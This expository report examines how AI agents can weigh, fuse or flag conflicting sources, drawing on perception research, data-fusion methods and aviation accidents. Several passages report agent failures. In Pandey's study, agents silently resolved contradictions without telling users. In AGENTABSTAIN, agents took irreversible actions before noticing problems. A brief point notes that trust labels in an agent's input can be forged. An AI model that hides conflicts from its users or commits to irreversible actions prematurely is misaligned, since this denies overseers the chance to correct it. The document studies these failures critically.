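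When a story contained contradictions, people looked more often and for longer at the words identifying the sources, remembered more of the sources, and mentioned more of them when summarising the story. In a second experiment, they were also better at remembering which source had made which statement. The researchers suggest that readers who can't fit two claims into one account of events can still make sense of the story by remembering who said what.

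In the news stories, the conflict made people more likely to keep the statements separate, each with its source. This is almost the opposite of what happens when people fuse two visual cues, where a moderate conflict disappears into the combined estimate. A summary that attributes each claim to its source also shows the reader that the sources disagree, so these people were doing something close to flagging.

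The experiment doesn't show whether the readers went on to believe the right source. The stories were also short, with only two statements to compare, and a reader might easily miss a contradiction between distant pages of two long reports. The causal inference model doesn't describe what these readers did either, because it assumes that the observer already knows how reliable each source is. Someone who reads that two officials disagree about the cause of a fire often has to find out who they are, and how they would know, before deciding how much to trust each one.

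## Does the common-cause test carry over to documents and tools?

An agent can't apply the causal inference model directly to two web pages, because pages rarely come with a known noise level and their answers are often names or categories instead of positions on a line. The agent can still compare explanations for a conflict by how probable each makes the two answers, but it needs more explanations than "one cause" and "two causes".

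### Same entity, same date, same definition

A flash and a sound have a common cause if one event produced both. Similarly, two statements have a common cause if they describe the same entity on the same date and use the same definition. If any of these differs, both statements may be true, and the agent should keep them separate.

Suppose one page says that Anna Keller was born in 1961 and another says 1984. There may be two Anna Kellers. Assume that pages about the same person give different birth years 2% of the time, because of mistakes, and pages about different people do so 98% of the time. If the agent starts with a 50% probability that the pages describe one person, the different years lower it to 2%, and matching years would have raised it to 98%. For a very common name, the starting probability might be only 1%, and matching years would raise it only to 33%. This is the same calculation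 as in the causal inference model, with a short list of probabilities in place of the bell curves.

In perception, the gap between cues is often the main evidence about whether they share a cause, but with documents the best evidence may be in the surrounding text. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got extracts that mentioned 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars. An agent that reads only the extracts would wrongly see a contradiction.

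Dates cause similar trouble. If an old review gives a price of €40 and the shop's own page gives €48, the price has probably gone up. The shop may never have charged the average, €44. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille et al., 2009) proposes storing each value with a time, a probability and an identifier for what it describes. But many pages don't give a time, so the agent has to infer one from when somebody saved the page.

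Differences in definition are harder to spot because the two sources may use the same word. In a workforce of 1,000, 40 people might have no job and be looking for one, while another 35 work part-time but want full-time work. An office that counts only the first group would report 4% unemployment, and one that counts both would report 7.5%. Finding out which office is more reliable wouldn't help, because each figure is correct under its own definition.

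Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, call evidence of this kind "wrong target" because it may be sound but answers a different question. They wrote pairs of problems with identical evidence and different questions. For example, similar past trends in sixth-grade maths support comparing two groups of schools on sixth-grade maths but not on ninth-grade maths. Two independent reviewers gave the same label to 95 of 98 problems, so people can apply the distinction consistently, at least to carefully written examples.

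All the conditions have to hold at once, so an agent that is 90% sure of each of the entity, the date and the definition is only 73% sure that its sources answer the same question, if its doubts are independent. Such mismatches can also be more common than misinformation. Of the 297 queries for which Cattan and colleagues found disagreement, 115 involved compatible answers about different things, 62 involved outdated pages and only 5 involved misinformation. They chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so these aren't the rates to expect from ordinary queries.

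### When agreement comes from copying

In the perceptual model, close agreement between two cues makes a common cause more likely, which supports fusing them. But pages can also agree because they all copied one report, and then they share its mistakes as well as its subject. Their agreement should then count for much less, as in the earlier formula for correlated errors.

Suppose each page on a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. One page gives odds of 4 to 1. Ten independent pages that agree give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1. If nine of the pages copied the tenth, the correct odds are still 4 to 1. An agent that ignores the copying will believe it has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when the chance is one in five.

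Copies can also outweigh a better source. If an agent treats three copies of a page that is right 80% of the time as independent, their combined odds are 64 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for a separate page that is right 95% of the time. The agent would be 77% sure of the copied answer, although the other answer has an 83% chance of being right.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, accurate sources often agree on the truth, but independent sources rarely make the same error. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare this to a teacher looking for cheating on a multiple-choice quiz. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. By Dong and colleagues' formulas, each shared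 true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40.

To use this test, the agent needs to know which answers are false, but working that out requires knowing which sources copied from which. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the truth, the accuracy of each source and the copying between sources in turn, and repeat until the estimates settle. They tested this on author lists for computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Simple voting gave the right list for 71% of the books. Accounting for differences in accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting for copying to 83%, and accounting for both to 87%. Being widely copied did not guarantee quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books.

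Copying is also common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. They also asked language models whether false claims about invented people were true. After reading one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. After three identical reports from different outlets, those rates rose to 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, could be due to chance. None of these is a current frontier model.

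Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story didn't make the models treat them as a single report. The note made no clear difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, true or false, although three reprints are worth as much as one report, and it had accepted claims from one report 64% of the time.

By contrast, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models largely discounted an exact repeat of a tool's message. The outlets' names may explain the difference. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three copies to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

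An agent can reduce the problem by reading only one report from each group of copies. In Metales and colleagues' simulation of a model learning from news, this lowered the share of copied lies that four judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and lowered the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. But the agent has to recognise the copies. A text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second program, which checked whether an article added new names, dates or figures, caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4. It caught only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

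The agent's own knowledge may not be independent evidence either, since a language model may have learned an error from the same pages it later retrieves. Kawada and Kellis found that models are more easily persuaded by wrong answers they were already inclined to give.

### Broken and dishonest sources

The basic perceptual model assumes that both senses are working. Tools can fail, so an agent also has to consider that a source may be broken. Suppose that thermometer A is broken on 1% of days and B on 10%, independently. The probability that only B is broken is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the probability that only A is broken is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. If the agent knows that exactly one is broken, the probability that it is B is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

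Usually the agent doesn't know that anything has failed. With readings of 4 and 14 in the cold store, it has to compare the probability that a thermometer has failed with the probability that someone has moved B, which happens on one day in ten. The table assumes that a broken thermometer is equally likely to show any temperature from −20 to 40 degrees, and uses the same noise and prior as the earlier example.

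| Explanation for readings of 4 and 14 | Probability before the readings | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Both work and measure the same air | 80% | 0.2% |
| Both work, but B is somewhere else | 9% | 57% |
| Only B is broken | 10% | 40% |
| Only A is broken | 1% | 2% |
| Both are broken | 0.1% | 0.2% |

When the model left out the possibility that a thermometer had failed, it assigned a 99.7% probability to the thermometers measuring different air. With that possibility included, there is a 40% chance that B is wrong and no vaccines are in danger. The size of the gap between the readings doesn't show whether B was moved or is broken, because either could easily make it show 14 degrees.

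People seem to discount large errors in a similar way. Shams and Beierholm describe an experiment by Wei and Körding, who altered what people saw of their own reaching movements. People corrected their next movement when the apparent error was moderate, but not when it was so large that something else had probably caused it.

A dishonest source is different from a broken one because its errors serve a purpose. Suppose that 90% of sellers honestly report whether a heater is safe, and the other 10% call every heater safe. Even if the honest sellers' tests are perfect, an unsafe heater has a 10% chance of being called safe, so a seller's claim that a heater is safe can raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of 10 at most. A seller who repeats the claim adds no evidence. But if a seller admits that the heater is unsafe, the agent can believe it, because only honest sellers do so.

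Searching for copied text can also fail when sources are dishonest. Metales and colleagues note that outlets which agree on a lie and write it up separately leave no copies to find. A message's stated origin can also be false. Kawada and Kellis point out that if an agent trusts text more because it is labeled as coming from a calculator, anyone who can write in that part of the agent's input gets the same trust. The agent needs proof from outside the text, such as a cryptographic code that the writer can't forge.

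### Answers with no midpoint

Suppose a company register gives a firm's head office as Paris and a news article gives it as Lyon. As with the meeting on Tuesday or Wednesday, there is no answer in between, so the agent can only choose one or split its belief between them. If adding the log-odds gives Paris 83%, an agent that has to print one address should normally choose Paris, but it should keep a record of the 17% chance of Lyon in case the next step is hard to undo.

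The size of the conflict also has no natural measure. Dong and colleagues' basic method treats any two values that don't match exactly as completely different. This works for Paris and Lyon, but it would also treat "AT&T Research" and "AT&T Labs-Research" as different, and Berti-Equille and colleagues give these as an example of two names for the same place. In the bookshop test, counting similar author lists as partial votes for each other raised the precision of voting from 71% to 74%.

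A source that reports categories has a pattern of mistakes instead of noise. Kawada and Kellis show that a single reliability number is enough only if the source's wrong answers are all equally likely. Suppose the article is right 80% of the time about which of 21 cities a firm is based in. If its errors are spread evenly, it says "Lyon" for a Paris firm 1% of the time, so a report of "Lyon" favors Lyon over Paris by 80 to 1. But if journalists often confuse the head office with the main factory, which is in Lyon, they might make that mistake 15% of the time. The report then favors Lyon by only about 5 to 1, even though the article's overall accuracy is the same.

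### Zadeh's two doctors

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer developed from work by Arthur Dempster, lets an agent assign some of the belief it draws from a source to "Paris or Lyon" without dividing it between the two cities. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their belief values, discards the contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to add to 1.

Lotfi Zadeh criticised this rule in 1979 with an example about two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) shows that the contradictory combinations account for 0.9999 of the total. Discarding them leaves only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for a tumour. Rescaling raises this to 1, so the combined diagnosis is a tumour with certainty, even though both doctors thought one very unlikely.

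Multiplying ordinary probabilities, with all three diseases equally likely beforehand, gives the same result, so the problem isn't peculiar to Dempster–Shafer theory. The tumour comes out as certain because the first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero and the second gave meningitis a probability of zero. If neither doctor could be wrong about that, a tumour really would be the only possibility left.

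| How the agent combines the doctors | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, if each doctor moves 0.001 from the favoured disease to the excluded one | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, treating each doctor as 90% reliable | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |

One defense of the theory, as *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) explains, is that Dempster's rule assumes fully reliable experts, and if they aren't, an analyst should discount each one's beliefs before combining them. The third row of the table shows the result of moving 10% of each doctor's belief to "any of the three". Another option is to skip the rescaling, which leaves 0.9999 on "contradiction" and makes the conflict obvious.

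R Project's *Zadeh Example* describes R. Haenni's 2005 argument that the fault lies in how Zadeh set up the problem. Each doctor considered only two of the three diseases, so the rule shouldn't be used to combine their opinions as if both had considered all three. The page shows that if the agent assumes only that one doctor or the other is right, 98% of the belief goes to "meningitis or concussion", and a tumour can have a probability of 2% at most. In *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, Shafer defends the rule more generally by arguing that users of Bayesian reasoning must also judge for themselves whether pieces of evidence are independent.

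*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* responds to the suggestion that users should check for high conflict first by arguing that no theory defines in advance how much conflict is too much.

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han designed a circuit that used two sets of electric currents to represent the doctors' beliefs of 90% and 10%. With both sets switched on, the lights for meningitis and concussion were equally bright and the tumour light was much dimmer, which matches the average. But currents that flow into the same light add up, so this doesn't show that averaging is the right way to combine evidence. If two independent doctors were each 90% sure of meningitis, the average would still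 be 90%, although their agreement should make the agent more confident.

An agent should never give an answer zero probability just because one source left it out, since a tool that returns only its top two answers hasn't ruled out the third.

### Where the numbers would come from

The senses get constant practice. Shams and Beierholm report evidence that people use several seconds of visual input to estimate how reliable their vision is, instead of judging each moment separately. Experience can also change the prior, sometimes in a surprising direction. In one experiment, people became more inclined to expect a common cause after repeated exposure to lights and sounds that were far apart.

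An agent can learn how reliable a tool is by using it every day, but it may see a web page only once. Even with a short record, it can't estimate a source's accuracy precisely. If it has checked 20 claims from a source and 18 were right, the source's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The strength of the evidence from the source's next yes-or-no answer could then be anywhere from about 2 to 1 to 35 to 1.

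Without a record, language models rely on the type of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts from fictional sources. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts, and all tended to prefer newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. These preferences may be reasonable as first guesses, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse them.

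An agent with only rough failure rates can try a range of them. Suppose it knows only that A fails on between 0.5% and 5% of days, and B on between 5% and 20%. If exactly one has failed, the probability that it was B is anywhere from 50% to 98%. The agent can act if it would do the same thing at both ends of that range. Here the calculation doesn't justify ignoring B's reading, and sending someone to look would be more useful than building a more elaborate model.

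### A guide to design or a loose analogy?

The case for using the model as a guide is that its central idea, comparing causal hypotheses, applies beyond locating sights and sounds. Shams and Beierholm report that the model also explains how people judge weight and keep their balance. Dong and colleagues' method for bookshops similarly compares hypotheses about who copied whom, and it made far fewer mistakes than voting. A designer who starts from the model will at least record the entity, date, definition and origin of each claim, because the agent needs them to compare the hypotheses.

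The analogy is arguably loose because the model succeeded in controlled experiments, usually with only two hypotheses to compare. An agent with two contradictory pages has an open-ended list of hypotheses and has to guess most of the probabilities. The 57% posterior in the cold store is less precise than it looks, because it depends partly on the assumption that broken thermometers give readings across a 60-degree range. With a 20-degree range, the most likely explanation would be that B is broken.

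The evidence supports borrowing the list of questions more than the formulas. If an agent has a long record of its sources, such as its own sensors or a set of bookshops that list the same books, it can estimate the probabilities and test them. For a page it has never seen before, checking the date and finding the original report will usually help more than calculating a posterior. Instructions require different questions because, unlike readings, they have no true value for the agent to estimate.

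## When should an agent tell someone about a conflict?

Somebody has to stop and read every flag. Staying silent does harm when the agent has fused two sources that it should have kept apart. An agent that has worked out how likely its sources are to share a cause can weigh that harm against the reader's time.

### A cost rule

Let q be the posterior probability of a common cause, c the cost of a flag, and L the loss from fusing two things that are really separate. Fusing without a flag has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and flagging costs c. The agent should therefore flag when

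(1 − q)L > c, which is the same as q < 1 − c/L

Suppose interrupting the cold store's manager does a twentieth as much harm as fusing readings from two different places, so c/L is 0.05. The agent should then flag the conflict whenever q is below 0.95. The earlier cut-off formula gives about 2.7 degrees at t = 0.95 and 6.1 degrees at t = 0.5. If the gap is between 2.7 and 6.1 degrees, the agent should fuse the readings, because a common cause is still the more likely explanation, and also tell the manager about the gap.

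The table compares four policies when c is 1, L is 20, the agent checks once a day, and someone has moved thermometer B on 10% of days.

| Policy | Days with a flag | Moves the agent reports | Flags that are real | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | – | 2.00 |
| Flag gaps above 6.1 degrees | 7% | 67% | 92% | 0.73 |
| Flag gaps above 2.7 degrees | 28% | 85% | 30% | 0.59 |
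| Always flag | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1.00 |

The 2.7-degree cut-off has the lowest cost, but seven in ten of its flags are false alarms.

That result comes from a simplified rule, which assumes that every flag costs the same and prevents the whole loss. If the manager acts on only half of the flags, each flag prevents half as much loss on average, and the best cut-off rises to 3.9 degrees. The rule also counts the full loss however similar the two temperatures are. But fusing readings from two shelves that differ by 1 degree does little harm, and most of the moves that the agent misses involve differences this small.

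The rule also assumes that separate causes are the only reason not to fuse. If a thermometer might be broken, 1 − q should become the probability that the fused estimate is badly wrong for any reason. Finally, someone has to put a value on c and L, and the manager usually knows more about both than the agent does.

### When another reading is worth its price

The agent could look for more evidence before deciding whether to flag the conflict. Suppose a camera can show whether B is in its usual place, and the agent interprets the image correctly 95% of the time. The value of the image is how much it reduces the expected loss from the agent's best decision.

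Readings of 4 and 7 leave a 5.5% probability that B has been moved. Without the camera, fusing silently has an expected loss of 0.055 × 20, or 1.1, so the agent should flag, which has a loss of 1. With the camera, the agent flags if B appears to have moved, which has a 10% chance of happening. Otherwise it fuses, with only a 0.3% probability that B has moved. The camera therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.85, from 1 to 0.15.

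| Readings | Probability that B has been moved | Lowest cost without the image | Cost with the image | Value of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2.4% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 7 | 5.5% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 and 10 | 44% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 and 14 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The image is most useful when the choice between fusing and flagging is close. For readings of 4 and 14, it is no use, because the agent would flag the conflict even if B seemed to be in place. It would still think it more likely that B had moved than that it had misread the image. If the agent also allowed for a broken thermometer, the image would have some value for these readings, since it would help the manager know whether to look for B or replace it.

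### Actions that nobody can undo

Turning the cooling up by half a degree is easy to reverse, so L is small. If L were twice c, the best cut-off would be 6.1 degrees. Sending the vaccines to a clinic is harder to reverse, because patients may receive them before anyone finds the mistake. If L were 1,000 times c, the agent should flag whenever q is below 0.999. Two identical readings of 4 give a q of only 0.976, so the agent should ask somebody before it ships the vaccines, however well the thermometers agree.

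An agent should also report a conflict before it takes an action that can't easily be undone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of paired tasks that tests whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that noticed a problem too late. For example, an agent may cancel a flight reservation and only then notice that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Telling the traveller at that point doesn't restore the seat. For tasks that change something in the outside world, Liu and colleagues therefore count an agent as having abstained only if it both holds back the critical action and explains why.

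The paper divides tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that commit to a change. An agent can reduce the risk by finishing its lookups and verification before it commits to a change. Reading the instructions carefully at the start isn't enough, because in 97 of the paper's 263 pairs of tasks the problem appears only after the agent has begun using its tools.

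Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If B is right about the air by the door, the vaccines there are spoiling while the agent waits for an answer. Moving them to the back of the store is a good interim step, because it protects them if B is right and otherwise wastes only some labour.

### What silent resolution destroys

The person who receives an answer often knows something that would settle the conflict. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to deploy an application. The agent's memory of earlier work contains one server address, but the developers' written procedure requires a newer one. The agent's instructions don't rank the two. The user may well know that the old server has closed, or that this one application still needs it, but won't know to say so unless told about the conflict.

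Pandey ran 52 such scenarios on three open-weight models, and in 89% of runs the agent didn't disclose the contradiction. In conflicts over facts and procedures, the agent followed the written procedure more often when it appeared closer to the task in the model's input. A user who sees only the finished deployment can't tell that the position of text in the input may have affected where the agent deployed.

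The loss grows when agents pass results to one another. Suppose the agent in the cold store fuses readings of 4 and 14 degrees and sends a second agent, which plans deliveries, an estimate of 6.0 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.89. The second agent combines this with a reading of 5 from another thermometer as precise as A. It gets 5.6 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.67, and calculates a chance of about one in 8,000 that the store is above 8 degrees. Yet if B is working, its reading alone makes it almost certain that the air by the door is above 8. The second agent's arithmetic is correct, but it has no reason to investigate, because two readings of 6 would have produced much the same message as 4 and 14.

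### Why not flag everything?

Real conflicts are usually rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of cases contain a real conflict, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the other cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 with a real conflict and 495 of the 9,900 without one, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

Catching the last ten conflicts would barely change the share of flags that are real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. The agent could also run a second check on each flagged case. If that check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, 77% of the remaining flags are real, but the agent misses 19 of the 100 conflicts instead of 10. Flagging only the kinds of case where conflicts are common also helps. If 10% of those cases contained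 a conflict, about two-thirds of the original detector's flags would be real.

By the cost rule, a flag that is real 15% of the time is still worth sending if missing a conflict is more than about seven times as bad as sending a flag. This assumes the reader gives the hundredth flag as much attention as the first. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The review notes that overriding an alert may often be justified, just as most dismissals would be correct if only 15% of flags were real. But a doctor who gets into the habit of dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

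Each false alarm takes up time and may also make the next real flag less effective, so a designer can't treat the burden of a flag as fixed.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. When the aircraft's computers detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

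The pilots' display listed the loss of automatic systems and gave a maximum speed, but it showed no message that the airspeeds disagreed. BEA notes that showing a maximum speed without a minimum could have led a crew to think the main risk was flying too fast. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and lost speed, and within a minute it was stalling, meaning its wings could no longer produce enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the incorrect speed readings lasted about a minute at most.

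The crew also did not respond effectively to an alarm that was correct. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. A different warning had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. In earlier incidents with unreliable airspeeds, almost all crews that heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Turbulence can trigger the warning briefly at high altitude, so pilots had some reason to distrust it.

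BEA listed the lack of a clear display of the airspeed conflict among the factors that explain the accident, and recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning. Such a warning might not have saved the flight. The pilots called out the loss of airspeed readings about ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but they never called for the corresponding procedure, and they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. A message that identified the conflict would at least have pointed them to the right procedure.

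It made sense for the autopilot to stop relying on inconsistent speeds, but disconnecting left two surprised pilots with an urgent task and no explanation. An agent that stops an urgent task when its sources disagree can leave its user in the same position.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. An automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it used only one sensor at a time.

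The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Someone had probably calibrated the left one wrongly during a repair. MCAS took its input from the left sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer hold the aircraft level.

Boeing had designed an alert for this kind of conflict. It was supposed to appear when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. But the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

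KNKT names both the reliance on one sensor and the missing alert as contributing factors, though the reliance on one sensor was probably more serious. The alert came with no instructions for the crew, and the pilots already had several other warnings, including messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The missing alert might have helped them understand the cause, but it wouldn't have stopped MCAS. Comparing the two sensors before acting could have, because when they differ by 21 degrees, neither is a safe basis for pushing the nose down.

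Boeing had also assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they needed to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. In terms of the cost rule, Boeing had set L too low because it overestimated how quickly people would correct the system's mistakes.

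That crew landed safely but didn't record their solution or the continuous stall warning in the maintenance log. The engineers who worked on the aircraft overnight and the pilots who flew it the next morning therefore lacked this information. KNKT counts the incomplete log as another contributing factor. In this case people, rather than software, resolved a conflict and left out evidence that the next people needed.

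### What a useful flag contains

A bare warning such as "sensor disagreement" leaves the reader to do most of the work. A better one for readings of 4 and 14 would be:

> Thermometer A reads 4°C and thermometer B reads 14°C. They normally agree to within 4.5 degrees. B has probably been moved to a warmer place, or it may be broken. I am leaving the cooling unchanged and have put the stock around B on hold. A hand-held reading next to B would show whether that stock is too warm.

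It names the sources, so a manager can resolve the conflict immediately if they know that B failed its last inspection or that a colleague was rearranging the shelves. It also gives the usual range, which shows the manager that a gap of 10 degrees is abnormal.

The pilots of flight 447 lacked the likely reason for the conflict. An agent should give that reason along with the main alternative, since a manager who hears only that B has been moved may not think of replacing it. The earlier calculation gave only rough probabilities for these explanations, so "probably" is more honest than a percentage.

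The default action matters because the manager may be asleep. It should be safe under each likely explanation and easy to reverse. The agent should also include in the flag when that default will stop being safe. If the stock by the door can survive only two hours at 14 degrees, the manager needs to know that.

The last part of the flag, which states what would settle the conflict, gives someone a request they can carry out. It also discourages weak checks, such as looking at B's display again.

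An agent can flag a conflict without interrupting anyone. It can add a line to its answer, or store both readings with the estimate so that a later agent or an investigator can find them. A stored record takes almost none of its readers' time until they need it, so the agent can keep one even for gaps far too small to justify a phone call.

### The case for quiet settlement and the case for disclosure

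People use agents partly to avoid making small decisions. Someone who asks for a train time doesn't want to hear that an old timetable gives a different one if the operator's current page is clear. The agent may also be better placed to judge than the user, since it has read both sources and the user may have only ten seconds to spare. An agent that reports every doubt can also hide the few important conflicts among hundreds of trivial ones, as the false-alarm arithmetic shows.

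The best argument for disclosure is that the agent may be wrong about how likely a conflict is. A person who sees the original readings can sometimes catch that error, which the agent's decision rule can't detect. Suppose the agent believes that someone moves B on one day in 100, when the true figure is one in ten. The cost rule then gives a cut-off of 5.6 degrees instead of 2.7, and the agent misses 30% of the moves instead of 15%. It will also get less feedback than it needs to correct its belief, because the manager never hears about the gaps it dismissed.

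These arguments are more compatible than they seem. The objections to disclosure are mostly objections to interrupting people, and a stored record doesn't interrupt anyone. So an agent has little excuse for discarding the values it didn't use, even when it is right to resolve a conflict without telling anyone. But a record helps only if someone reads it in time. Before an irreversible action, the agent has to show the conflict to someone who can still stop the action.

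## Do current models weight and separate cues as people do?

The rule for flagging requires the probability that two sources share a cause. The agent in the cold store could calculate it because its designer supplied the noise levels and the prior. A language model given a sentence and a picture has only what it learned in training. Researchers have begun to measure how models handle such inputs, using methods from experiments on people. They control how clear each input is and measure how far it moves the answer. Most of this work uses vision-language models, which take both text and images, and most of it is about weighting. There is much less evidence on whether models can tell that two inputs are about different things.

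### One stimulus in two formats

Ma and colleagues gave nine models simple estimation tasks, such as judging how far along a line a marker sits. In three of the tasks, a model could get the stimulus as text, as a picture, or as both. In text form, a line was a row of typed characters and a maze was a written description of the path. The text and picture always showed the same thing, so any disagreement came from the model's own misreadings. In some runs, the experimenters blurred the picture.

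Researchers tested each model with text alone, with pictures alone, and with both. They calculated the best weighted average of the text-only and picture-only answers, then compared its error with the model's error when it had both inputs. In a task about the lengths of two lines, many of the models gave a blurred picture less weight, as the weighting rule requires. But a second input didn't reliably improve the answers. Only Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate with both inputs than with either alone on all three tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more accurate on two.

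OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models overall but combined the inputs poorly. In the maze task, it had to estimate the straight-line distance from the start of a path to its end. With the written description alone, its typical error was 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. With the picture alone, it was 20%. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the weighting rule gives the picture a weight of only about 0.0025, but GPT-5 Mini's answers show that it relied on the picture more than that. Even a weight of 0.1 would raise the error from 1% to 2.2%.

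Ma and colleagues also scored whether each model shifted in the right direction when conditions changed. For example, an observer with a blurrier picture should rely more on the range of values it has seen before. GPT-5 Mini had the highest total of the nine models, 11.9 out of 15 across the three tasks. The score counts only the direction of each shift, not its size, so a model can score well and still give a bad source far too much weight.

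With both inputs, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its answers from each input alone. This is possible because a model with both inputs can use one to help interpret the other, while the average only combines two finished answers. The model might take a rough position from the picture and then count typed characters near that point. A random forest, a statistical method that can fit non-linear relationships, predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers from its separate ones better than a weighted average did. This suggests that Llama-4 Maverick combines its inputs non-linearly, but doesn't show how.

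The experimenters switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 Mini. The remaining reasoning may explain that model's nearly perfect score on written mazes. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the text contradicts the picture

Barua and colleagues built 2,765 items in which a passage and an image disagree. In one, the passage describes an overcast, grey sky, the photograph shows a clear blue one, and the question asks what colour the sky is. Other items use scanned documents, such as an invoice whose number differs from the one in the text. The researchers tested four small open-weight models, blurring the image to six different degrees and randomly replacing between none and all of the passage's words.

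They didn't ask the model to write an answer. They measured the probabilities it gave to "grey" and to "blue" and took the log-odds, first with the question alone, then with only the passage, only the image, and both. The question alone gives the model's prior. Subtracting the prior from the second and third measurements gives the evidence from each source. Their rule then predicts the fourth:

log-odds with both = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

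If both weights are 1, this is the ordinary addition of log-odds. A weight below 1 means a source counts for less when the other is present than it does alone.

The researchers fitted the two weights for each model and type of image, using only cases in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds for new items in which both sources were degraded. The table gives R squared, the share of the variance that each rule explained, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

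| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source is surer | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, with both weights at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

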